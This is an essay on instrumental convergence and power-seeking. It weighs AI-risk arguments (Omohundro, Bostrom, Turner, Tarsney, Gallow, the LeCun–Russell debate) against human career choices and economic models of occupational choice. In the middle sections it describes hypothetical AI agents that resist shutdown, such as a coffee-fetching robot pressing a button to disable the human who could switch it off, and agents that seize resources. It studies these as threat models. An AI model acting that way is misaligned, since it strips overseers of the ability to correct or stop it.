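# Do differences in intrinsic goals explain why equally capable agents acquire different amounts of resources?

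## What instrumental convergence says, and why human careers are offered as evidence

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as money, computing power and their own survival, because these help with almost any aim. Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) developed the idea to predict what a machine would do when nobody knows its exact goals. The hypothesis also covers people, but they seem at first to be poor evidence for it. For example, two students might finish a mathematics degree with the same marks, after which one becomes a professor of number theory and the other runs a hedge fund. Thirty years later, the fund manager might own a hundred times as much. If money helps with almost any aim, it is unclear why the number theorist did not pursue it too.

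The obvious answer is that the two wanted different things. Testing it requires separating several ideas that people often conflate in everyday speech. An intrinsic goal, often called a "final goal" in the literature, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with another goal. The number theorist wants theorems for their own sake and probably wants a salary because it helps with other goals.

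Resources are things an agent can put to many uses, such as money, assets, computing power, access, and staff. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including through other people. An agent can have one kind of power without another. The essay *Three Notions of "Power"* gives the example of Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to him, and he often sent them home with gifts worth more than those they had brought. Zhu Di had authority over the envoys, but apparently not much bargaining power.

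Capability means how well an agent can achieve what it attempts. Researchers cannot observe it directly in people, so they use test scores, grades or research output instead. Every human is a bounded agent, with limited time, attention, foresight and lifespan. Being bounded is different from having a satiable goal, which a finite amount of resources can meet fully or nearly so. A mathematician who could fill ten more lifetimes with proofs is bounded but not satiated, while someone who only wanted a house by the sea and now has one is satiated, however many years they have left.

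### The original claim

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007; in print February 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include self-improvement, protection of the system's own goals, self-protection, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources.

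The usual example is a robot that cares only about chess. In a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that this robot will act to prevent anyone from switching it off, because a robot that is off plays no more chess. It will also seek space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them helps with almost any goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds money, which the robot could use to buy chess books and hire tutors, even though it was not designed to seek wealth.

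Bostrom (2012) named the hypothesis and gave it its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that some instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A more intelligent agent is therefore more likely to notice its instrumental reasons. This makes it more puzzling that equally capable people acquire different amounts of resources, since a first-rate number theorist, for example, should easily see how money is useful.

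Bostrom also notes that people usually seek far more than their biological needs require, partly for comfort but largely for social reasons such as status, mates, friends and influence. He argues that even a machine outside any competitive society, which would lack those social reasons, might not stop at a modest amount. Mature technology could turn raw matter and energy into almost anything an agent values, and self-copying space probes would let it acquire more with very little effort. Even an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check its count repeatedly, provided that doing so had no downside for it.

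Bostrom grants that agents without easy ways to acquire resources, or to turn them into something useful, may often find acquisition not worth the effort. The same may hold for agents who compete with others of similar powers. Both exceptions fit human life fairly well. A mathematician would have to give up years of mathematics to make a fortune, and would be competing for it with plenty of other able people. With these qualifications, the thesis predicts that number theorists will pursue some resources, such as a post, a grant and good students, which they do, but not that they will get rich. How much more a rational agent should acquire is a separate question, which the philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney have analysed.

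### The appeal to human beings

The best-known person to cite humans as evidence against the hypothesis is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was chief AI scientist at Facebook, later Meta. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question" that machines will one day match human intelligence in all domains, but he doubts the hypothesis's account of what intelligence makes an agent want.

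LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador set out the argument on 26 September 2019 in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article on *Scientific American*'s blog network. They wrote that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, never the goal itself. In their view, some animals seek dominance because evolution gave them the urge, and AI systems have no such history. They also wrote that "those who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest among us."

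LeCun returned to the theme in a 2023 social media post. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he argued that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, that the urge to dominate varies from person to person, and that it has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". He compared future AI to a brilliant member of staff who does not want the leader's job. In a *Financial Times* interview quoted in Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character*, LeCun offered Albert Einstein as the counterexample to any link between intellect and a wish to rule. He made a stronger claim in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, saying that the two are mostly inversely related among humans. Steven Pinker had made a similar case earlier. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his complaint that stories of AI takeover project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

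These pieces contain no data on people, only a generalisation and the example of a famous physicist. Even if the generalisation is true, it supports LeCun's argument less than he needs, because Bostrom had already accepted most of it. The claim that intelligence does not fix an agent's goals is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The disagreement is over whether agents that do not want power for its own sake will pursue it anyway.

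*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves a Facebook thread under the 2019 article in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, made this point. Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The only reward comes from fetching coffee. The model also has a "human" who has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and a button that disables the human. The best policy for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even though the agent has no hatred, survival instinct or taste for power.

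LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived. He also argued that nobody sensible would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, and that designers could add new terms to the objective when something went wrong. He added that physical attack could stop a rogue machine, as could a second machine built only to defeat it. Zador objected to the word "optimal" because, outside the toy example, attacking humans invites retaliation and so would rarely be the best way to get coffee.

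Russell was right on the narrow point that an agent can have reason to seize control without wanting control. The model shows this, and no observation about Einstein's temperament bears on it. But pressing the button in the model takes no effort or resources, and the objections from LeCun and Zador are mostly about how much seizing control would take and how soon the goal is met. Alex Turner, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout, later called the whole debate "really, really confused". Turner thought the participants should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to do it, given a realistic environment and a spread of possible objectives.

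One remark in the thread is more relevant to careers. LeCun claimed that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate. This is weak evidence, because an orangutan that lives alone has little to gain from commanding others. *Don't Fear the Terminator* itself reports that male orangutans occasionally fight over females, where there is something to win. LeCun's view of laws also counts against his claim. In the same thread, he says that laws create instrumental goals such as "don't steal" in order to avoid punishment, and he relies on such goals to keep people in line. Still, the claim deserves a serious test in humans, because the number theorist mostly doesn't pursue money even though it would be useful.

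### Power as a means

*The Game of Dominance*, a forum post that answered LeCun in 2023, argues that dominance results from conflict, regardless of how the parties feel about it. Whenever two agents rank possible futures differently and cannot both get their way, one comes closer to its goal than the other. An agent that can predict the effects of its actions will look for ways to win. Intelligence in the ordinary sense is only one asset in such a contest, along with connections, money, ruthlessness and other people's trust. The post also draws the opposite lesson from the example of the brilliant, unambitious staff member, because dictators often began in that position and a capable AI might gain most by being useful until people handed decisions over to it.

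In the comments, the post's author, who had been chief executive of several companies, reported never having wanted to dominate anyone, only to do a good job and keep promises to shareholders. In the author's view, most people want money and power mainly for other ends, such as admiration, comfort or beating a competitor. A second commenter compared seeking power to poisoning ants in a kitchen, which people do effectively without any instinct for it. Bostrom had made the same point with tax returns, which almost everyone has reason to file even though nobody has a drive to do so.

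These replies refute the idea that an agent must crave power to seek it, but they don't explain the case of the number theorist. If ordinary people want money mainly as a means, then people with all sorts of intrinsic goals have a reason to earn a lot of it, yet some act on that reason far more than others.

The argument came up again after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Amodei took the danger of power-seeking AI seriously but criticised those who treat it as inevitable. He wrote that they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and that they assume an AI model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, which he said is not what Anthropic's researchers see.

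Readers then fought over the passage online. One objected that instrumental convergence already has a good record outside AI, as a description of markets, biology, computer security and much human rivalry. Another defended Amodei: an agent can have an incentive, know that it has one, and not follow it. Many highly capable people are in that position with respect to power. The first reader answered that there are countless ways to fall short and little to learn from them, and that the place to look is cut-throat competition, where outsized success is possible and nobody caps the time or resources. (Amodei's defender suggested that the dispute might turn on whether future AI systems will reason from goals or act from trained habit; the first reader replied that the answer would not change their position.)

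Each reader was looking at a different group of people. A study of hedge funds will find people who pursued money hard, because the others left or never applied. It can show what sort of agent ends up holding resources when agents compete for them, but not what fraction of able agents compete. The defence of Amodei has the opposite weakness. Many capable people hold little power, but it does not follow that they declined it, since some tried and failed and some never had the chance.

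### Five explanations of divergence

At least five things could make two apparently equal people end up with unequal fortunes. Each should leave its own traces.

- Goals. The number theorist cares more about mathematics, and the fund manager more about money or what it buys. If so, people who say at eighteen that they want to be rich should end up richer than equally able classmates who do not. Researchers who hold two job offers should sometimes take the lower-paid one, and should give up more pay the more they care about the work itself.

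- Ability. The two were never equal in the ways that matter for earning money. Equal marks in algebra can hide unequal skill at selling, managing or bearing risk. In that case the gap should shrink as the measures of skill improve, and the number theorist would have earned an ordinary wage in finance.

- Opportunity. One of them had a relative at a bank, or graduated in a year when banks were hiring. People with the same wants and the same skills should then diverge according to birth year, place and family, and opening a door should change who walks through it.

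- Luck. Here the difference comes from chance events after the start, such as a fund's first good year or a grant that a panel narrowly turned down. Nothing anyone could have measured beforehand would forecast who ended up ahead, and near-identical people on either side of an accident would drift apart.

- Satiable wants. Both may like money equally well up to a point, but the number theorist reaches that point on a professor's salary. People whose wants are satiable should ease off once they have enough, and a windfall should make them work less or stop trying to earn more.

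Goals and satiable wants are the hardest pair to separate, because a limit on what someone wants is itself a fact about their goals. The useful difference is in how people respond to more wealth. A number theorist who simply prefers mathematics to money might still gladly take a large sum and spend it on research assistants, whereas one whose wants are satiated would have little use for it.

Career outcomes can also change people's goals, so it matters when the goals are measured. Someone who failed to get rich may decide afterwards that money never mattered much, and someone who prospered in finance may come to care about it more. A survey of forty-year-olds would then find a correlation between goals and wealth even if goals had caused none of the difference in wealth.

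## How much an agent should acquire, in theory

Instrumental convergence predicts that the number theorist will make some effort to get money, but not how much. In their pursuit of money, the number theorist and the fund manager differ only in the amount of effort they make.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the thesis into three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
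- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom treats the second claim as following from the first. Thorstad thinks it needs its own argument, because agents have several goals and won't always serve one at the expense of the rest. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He still very much hopes to receive his monthly salary, so Goal Pursuit is as true of him as of a bank robber. As he points out, the claim doesn't specify how much power an agent will seek. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit specifies an extreme degree. Human careers fall somewhere between earning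 a monthly salary and controlling the world, and none of the three claims specifies where.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow similarly distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he writes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try for it, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and who would be making a mistake by stopping to gather resources, since that would only delay the delivery.

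### Agents with random goals

We can predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals by supposing that the goals are random and working out what the agent would probably do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, does this with decision trees, branching diagrams of choices and chance events that end in a fixed set of outcomes. The agent gives each outcome a utility from 0 to 1 for how much it wants that outcome, then takes the path with the highest expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

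Tarsney puts only three conditions on the random utilities: every outcome has the same chance of getting a high utility, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. He then defines three degrees of convergence by how such an agent chooses between two options. A ranking of options is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to.

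In this framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose one branch of the tree allows everything that another allows, and more. A random agent is more likely to take the wider branch, but it may not, because the extra options could be useless to it. If the wider branch extends the range in every direction, so that the agent can get a little more of whatever it wants, it will take that branch with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power work roughly like this, though he concedes that treating a resource as useful for every end involves "quite a bit of idealization".

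This result supports instrumental convergence. It also implies that an agent certain to prefer the wider branch will risk some bad outcome to reach it, provided the risk is small enough given the agent's utilities. When the preference is not certain, Tarsney makes no claim about how much likelier a random agent is to choose more power over less, because the answer depends on exactly how one draws the agent's goals.

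Most real choices are messier, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will choose. His proof compares two positions, shown here with ten outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a 3 in 12 chance and the rest 1 in 12 each.

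An agent that would be happy with anything except one outcome does better in the first position, where it can avoid that outcome entirely, than in the second, where it faces that outcome 1 time in 12. An agent that wants only one of the ten does better in the second position, where its chance of success is 1 in 4 rather than 1 in 9. Neither position gives more power in a sense that both agents would care about, so comparing the positions by power won't predict which agent takes which. Much the same seems true of careers. Someone who mainly wants to avoid poverty has reason to want a secure pension, while someone who wants one rare discovery may prefer a risky job in the right laboratory.

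Predictions about power-seeking improve when an agent could gain nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer another position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, and an agent with a good chance of getting it might give up a lot to do so, unless its prospects were already very good without it. Tarsney writes that in a world like the present one, even the most powerful people cannot aspire to anything close to absolute power, and that seeking power is risky and rules out some desirable things, such as a quiet private life. People choose careers in that world, so his model predicts rather little about the number theorist.

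### Counting options

An earlier and better-known paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), reaches a similar conclusion by counting options. It uses Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used for his coffee-fetching robot. In its main example, an agent stands at a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a single state that the agent can never leave. The other two lead to a left room and a right room, and the agent cannot come back from either. Each room has two states. In the right room, the agent can stay in whichever state it prefers. In the left room, it can stay in only one and must leave the other every time it enters.

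If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 1/2 per step on average, because the agent has to take whatever reward that state carries. The right-hand room is worth 2/3, the average of the better of two random draws. The left-hand room is worth about 0.58 to a very patient agent, because the agent can collect its second reward only every other step. Turner and colleagues define power as this kind of average, the value an agent can expect from a position across many possible goals.

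The theorem does not depend on that way of drawing rewards. Whenever a set of rewards makes it best to go left, swapping the rewards between matching states produces a set that makes it best to go right. Going right is therefore best for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as going left, which is the sense in which "most" goals favour it. But an agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to go left or right, since it gets no benefit from later choices.

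Turner and colleagues did not calculate how many options an agent should collect, but extending their example shows what the answer depends on. If each option's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of *n* options averages *n*/(*n* + 1). Going from two options to four raises the average from 0.67 to 0.80, but going from 100 to 200 raises it only from 0.990 to 0.995. If collecting options takes any time or effort, an agent with goals like these will stop early. If the rewards instead follow an exponential distribution, in which a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest, each doubling of the options adds about as much as the last one did, so the agent has reason to continue for much longer. Both agents want more options and reason perfectly, and they differ only in how much more their goals lead them to value the best outcome than ordinary ones.

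The theorem is also about staying alive and keeping options open, not accumulating resources. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents accumulate resources if they care about the distant future almost as much as the present. Thorstad objects that the conjecture does not follow. As Turner and colleagues define power, an agent gains it whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, and an agent that wants to save whales or drink green tea can do this without amassing many resources.

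He also doubts that counting states is informative. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of many connected states in which the agent can only count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards favour going there and never leaving. One could accept that most agents would choose to count sheep forever, but it is more natural to reply that an agent would value all those states about equally. In that case, the number of states no longer shows what agents will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

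Thorstad's last objection is the most relevant to people. Swapping an agent's rewards around shows what it would do if it had different goals, but he argues that this reveals little about what it will do with the goals it has. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and listing more crimes he might have preferred does not make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, even if most possible goals favour earning a fortune, most actual mathematicians may have goals that don't, and only data on actual people can show whether that is so.

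Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result beyond perfectly optimal agents in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), but Turner has since become more sceptical too. In May 2023, Turner added a note to an older blog post about the original theorem, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", mainly because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

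### Whole plans and first steps

Gallow also assumes random desires but finds much less convergence. He proves that a random agent making a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. With more acts, some become more likely than others, but each of three acts still has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, and each of four at least 12.5%.

That minimum holds only if the agent can care about how it reaches a result as well as the result itself. Gallow thinks this is the realistic case, since an agent that loves calculating digits of pi might not want to take time off to gather resources, even if it would end up with more digits. Tarsney allows that an agent might simply dislike seeking power, and that nobody could then be certain what it would do. People clearly do care how they reach a result. The number theorist would not see thirty years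 of mathematics and thirty years of trading as equivalent, even if both led to the same published theorems.

Gallow finds that agents with random desires lean towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping their current desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. The last bias is the closest to resource-seeking. He illustrates it with a game in which the agent sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, an agent with random desires would take the first one a tenth of the time, because one of the later prizes is usually better.

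He warns against reading this as a bias towards survival or wealth. Suppose an agent can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. More of the available plans begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent that picks a plan at random and sticks to it will probably pull the trigger. He also points out that an option can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely say either.

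Gallow's negative result faces a good objection. He proves that any two plans are equally likely to beat each other, but a plan is a whole sequence of steps, and the convergence thesis is about the early ones. Suppose nine out of ten life plans begin with a few years of earning money. If no plan has an advantage over any other, the best of the ten will still begin with earning money nine times out of ten, which is all the thesis requires. Gallow's own prize game has the same structure, so his result is compatible with nearly every agent starting by acquiring something.

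His examples also omit any early step that makes later actions more effective, as getting money does in addition to adding options. He would presumably reply by appealing to the bias against leaving things to chance, since he notes that the results of better technology are hard to predict, which counts against seeking it. Nobody has shown which effect is larger in general. I would put more weight on the objection, because people who set out to do something large usually begin by getting money, staff or a position.

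### An illustrative model of time and resources

These models mostly leave out what an agent gives up to acquire resources. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that does deal with resources directly. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to get the most total value. The agent is willing to take resources from a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so whenever they would produce more value elsewhere. It therefore gives up nothing by taking resources unless it cares about the region they come from. People, however, give up their own time for most of what they acquire, and few are indifferent to losing it.

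The model below adds this cost. It is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no data. An agent has one unit of time and spends a share *s* of it acquiring resources. Its earning ability, *w*, is what it would acquire by doing nothing else, and *M* is the wealth it already has. It chooses *s* to make this as large as possible:

(M + ws)^α × (1 − s)^(1−α)

The first bracket is the agent's resources and the second is the time it keeps for itself. The resource share, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much its goal depends on resources as against its own time. A little more earning raises the value of the first part by a proportion αw/(M + ws) and lowers that of the second by (1 − α)/(1 − s). The agent does best where these are equal, which gives:

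s = α − (1 − α)M/w

If the answer is negative, the agent acquires nothing. With no existing wealth, *s* is α. The table compares two agents that both have an earning ability of 100.

| Resource share α | Existing wealth | Time spent acquiring | Amount acquired | Total held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0% | 0 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 40% | 40 | 90 |

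Both agents start with nothing and acquire resources, as instrumental convergence predicts. One acquires six times as much as the other, although they are equally rational and able. Instrumental convergence is therefore compatible with large differences in how much agents acquire.

The resource share, α, depends on both how much someone loves money and how much money can do for their goal. Number theory takes many hours of a person's own thought, and money cannot buy much of that, so α is low. A particle physicist might care about discovery just as purely but need an accelerator, which makes α high. The physicist would pursue grants, staff and access to machines, so a study of bank balances alone would miss most of what they had acquired.

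Time can also change how much an agent should acquire. At 5% growth a year, savings grow about sevenfold in 40 years. Suppose that an agent with an earning ability of 100 must divide its time between earning and free time in two separate years, 40 years apart, and needs its resources only at the end. If its free time is equally valuable in both years, it should earn only in the first. With α at 0.1, it spends a fifth of that year earning, saves 20 and ends up with about 140. With α at 0.6, it spends the whole first year earning and ends up with about 700. To an observer in the first year, the second agent would seem to care only about money, even though it also values free time.

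This is the strongest argument for expecting patient agents to accumulate first, whatever their final goals. It fails if the agent may not live to spend its savings, if it values a unit of resources in 40 years at only a seventh of a unit now, or if the early years are the best ones for the work itself, as a mathematician may well believe.

### What to test in people

The model predicts that every agent without wealth will acquire something, but this is a weak test of the model. The formula guarantees the result by giving an agent with no resources a score of zero, and real people need some resources to survive. It would be more informative to learn whether people with very different aims seek the same general-purpose means, such as savings, staff or influence, beyond what they need to live on.

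The model predicts that people of equal earning ability will still acquire different amounts, and that goals recorded beforehand will predict who acquires more. The amounts alone can't show that goals are responsible, because differences in ability can produce the same amounts. Two agents who both have α = 0.2, but have earning abilities of 50 and 300, would acquire 10 and 60, just as the first pair did. The two cases differ in how the agents use their time. These agents both spend 20% of it earning, while the first pair spent 10% and 60%. The model also predicts that goals make a larger absolute difference among more able people. The gap between agents with α = 0.1 and α = 0.6 is 50 at an earning ability of 100, and 500 at an earning ability of 1,000.

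To explain why an agent would accept lower pay, we also have to assume that some work is partly its own reward. Suppose that two jobs each take half of an agent's time. The first pays 50. In the second, the agent spends a fifth of its working hours on problems it would have chosen anyway, so it effectively has 0.6 of its time for itself instead of 0.5. With no other wealth, an agent with α at 0.6 would take the second job for anything above about 44, while one with α at 0.1 would accept about 10. Real pay cuts are unlikely to be so steep, but people whose goals depend least on resources should still give up the most. Someone who doesn't enjoy the problems would give up nothing, however little they cared about money. Someone might also take lower pay now because the job leads to higher pay later, so a test has to look at later earnings too.

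A windfall should reduce how much people earn, and lottery prizes come close to an experimental test of this. In the model, each unit of new wealth reduces the amount an agent acquires by 1 − α, until it stops acquiring altogether. After a small windfall, the earnings of the agent with α at 0.1 fall by 90% of the windfall, and those of the agent with α at 0.6 fall by 40%. The people who were least interested in earning should therefore reduce their earnings by the largest fraction of what they receive.

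An agent with a satiable goal would also stop earning after a large enough windfall, so stopping alone doesn't show which kind of agent it is, but its response to a pay rise could. The agent that stopped earning when it received 50 would start again if its earning ability rose above 450, because what it could earn would then be worth the time. An agent that wanted only 30 in total, and now has 50, would not go back to work at any wage.

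## How economists infer goals from choices

Researchers can't directly observe a person's resource share. They can usually see which job someone took and what it paid, but both depend on skill and opportunity as well as goals. Economists have three main tools for inferring what people want from such observations.

### The Roy model

The economist A. D. Roy published the standard model of occupational choice in 1951. *Identification of Models of the Labor Market* (French and Taber, 2010) describes a version in which each worker can either hunt or fish, would earn a certain wage at each, and takes whichever job pays more. All the workers have the same goal, which is income, but they earn different amounts because their skills differ.

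In the generalised Roy model, workers care about a job's other features as well as its pay. Each worker adds the pay to the money value they put on those features, and takes the job with the higher total. The table shows three invented workers choosing between finance and research, with all figures in thousands of dollars a year.

| Worker | Pay in finance | Pay in research | Extra value of research to the worker | Job taken |
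|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 200 | 80 | 20 | Finance |
| Ben | 70 | 90 | 0 | Research |
| Chloe | 200 | 80 | 150 | Research |

Chloe would join Ana in finance in Roy's original model, but in the generalised version research is worth 230 to her, so she takes the lower wage. Ana likes research too, but not enough to give up 120 for it. Ben has no special liking for research and does it because it pays him better.

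The two researchers earn 85 on average, which is 115 less than Ana earns in finance. Chloe gave up 120 by avoiding finance and Ben gained 20, so this gap overstates their average sacrifice of 50.

To calculate it, we had to know what Ben and Chloe would have earned in finance, which a survey of earnings doesn't include. The survey would list only three wages: 200, 90 and 80. Those wages would be the same if Chloe could have earned only 75 in finance and had taken the better-paid job.

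This problem is general. Mourifié, Henry and Méango (2017), in *Sharp Bounds for the Roy Model*, note that earlier statistical results imply that a model without tastes, in which people have only unrelated skills for each sector, can reproduce any distribution of outcomes. They show that when the outcome is just success or failure, such as whether a graduate finds a permanent job, researchers can test the basic model only if they observe something that affects success in one sector alone. The working paper *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation in a Generalized Roy Model*, however, shows that under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can use wages from a single survey to infer a non-monetary value that everyone attaches to an occupation. But the number theorist and the fund manager presumably differ in how much they value mathematics, and a value common to everyone cannot explain that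 difference.

The simplest versions of the model also assume that workers know what they would earn in each job, but real applicants have to guess. In her lecture slides *Scientific workforce* (2015), the economist Heidi Williams cites Paula Stephan's argument that would-be scientists often choose the career because they love the subject, while knowing little about how recent graduates have fared. If someone takes a research job expecting it to lead to a well-paid professorship, the choice reflects that expectation as well as their preferences.

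### Compensating differentials

A compensating differential is the pay a worker gives up for a pleasant feature of a job, or the extra pay they receive for an unpleasant one. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who observed that public hangmen earned more because their work was obnoxious. *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015) explains the modern theory using Sherwin Rosen's 1986 example of clean and dirty jobs. Rosen assumes that workers are equally productive and differ only in how much they dislike dirt. Each worker takes a dirty job if the extra pay exceeds the minimum they would accept for tolerating the dirt, and wages adjust until every job is filled.

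The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose five equally able people can all earn 100 in finance, and would give up at most 60, 40, 20, 5 and 0 of that to do research instead. If there are two research posts, the pay cut has to settle between 20 and 40. A larger cut would leave a post empty, and a smaller one would attract a third applicant. If it settles at 30, the two researchers earn 70 each, although one would have worked for 40 and the other for 60.

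Now suppose that employers open two more posts. To fill all four, they have to reduce the pay cut from 30 to less than 5, even though nobody's tastes have changed and the average person would still give up 25 to do research. The pay cut reflects the tastes of the marginal worker, who is close to indifferent between the two jobs. Workers who are keener on research get what economists call a rent, meaning that the job is worth more to them than the least they would have accepted. The pay gap between research and finance can therefore be small even if many researchers care enormously about research.

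A pay gap can also have nothing to do with tastes. Williams describes Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets's study of why American physicians earned about 32% more than dentists in the same communities. Four times as many people applied to medical schools as to dental schools each year, which suggested that the gap was larger than it needed to be to attract doctors. Friedman and Kuznets concluded that the gap existed mainly because the American Medical Association deliberately restricted the number of doctors. It would have been a mistake to infer that dentists accepted lower pay because they preferred dentistry, since some of them may have wanted to be doctors but been kept out.

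Differences in ability cause a further problem. In a passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Labor Economics* (2012), Rosen wrote that workers with greater earning capacity would "spend" some of it on better working conditions, which is why the worst jobs also tend to pay badly. Suppose an able worker can earn 200 in a dull job or 170 in an interesting one, while a less able worker can earn 80 or 60 in the same jobs. If the able worker takes the interesting job and the other takes the dull one, interesting work seems to pay 90 more, even though each worker would earn less in the interesting job.

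Something like this seems to have happened in early estimates. Williams reports that a 1977 study by Robert Lucas matched wages to official descriptions of occupations and found that jobs requiring physical strength paid less, although the theory suggests they should pay more. Brown, in *Equalizing Differences in the Labor Market* (1980), tried to remove the effect of ability by comparing each young man only with himself over time, but many of the estimates still had the wrong sign.

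Brown's result suggests that fixed differences in ability don't fully explain the missing pay gap. It does not rule out a trade-off between pay and working conditions, because the data described the average job in each occupation rather than each man's actual job. Men may also have changed jobs because they had become more productive, which would raise their pay and improve their conditions at the same time. The lack of a pay gap in ordinary wage data is therefore weak evidence against the idea that people accept lower pay for work they like.

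### Revealed preference

Revealed-preference theory tests whether one person's choices are consistent with each other. It does not address who earns what. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace the theory to Paul Samuelson's proposal of 1938. Samuelson reasoned that if someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal that they prefer the first. They should not then buy the second when they could afford the first.

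Suppose books cost $10 and concert tickets $20, and a woman with $100 buys two books and four tickets. The next month the prices are reversed, and she spends $100 on four books and two tickets. In each month, she could have bought the other month's basket for $80, so her first purchase suggests that she prefers the first basket and her second suggests that she prefers the second. No fixed preference for having more of these goods can explain both purchases.

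The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this rule to chains of any length. If a person's choices reveal that they like A at least as much as B, B at least as much as C, and C at least as much as A, GARP requires that the rejected basket was not strictly cheaper in any of those choices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases passes this test if and only if some utility function that always favours having more explains every purchase on the list.

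The condition that more is better is essential. Without a restriction like this, every set of choices is consistent with maximising utility, because the person might be indifferent between everything (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

Even with that condition, passing the test may mean little. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) give an example with two budgets in which about 82% of possible pairs of choices pass when there are two goods, and about 95% when there are three. They prove that if the number of choices stays fixed and relative prices vary enough, the share that passes approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. Careers differ in many ways, including pay, hours, colleagues, location and security, and most people choose between jobs only a few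 times, so almost any working life would probably look consistent. This also matters for choice tests on language models.

Consistent choices also don't reveal a person's motives. The essay *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes Sen's example of a guest who declines the last apple on the table because other people are present, even though the guest may want it very much. A mathematician might likewise stay at a university out of loyalty to a supervisor. In a 1977 passage quoted in Philosophy Etc's *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complained that economists expect a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, ideals and actual choices.

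### The circularity objection

These difficulties lead to the objection that explaining careers by goals is circular. Suppose we say that a number theorist became a professor because she preferred mathematics to money, but our only evidence for that preference is that she became a professor. If she had joined a hedge fund, we could have said just as confidently that she preferred money. Since the explanation would have fitted either choice, it doesn't explain why she became a professor.

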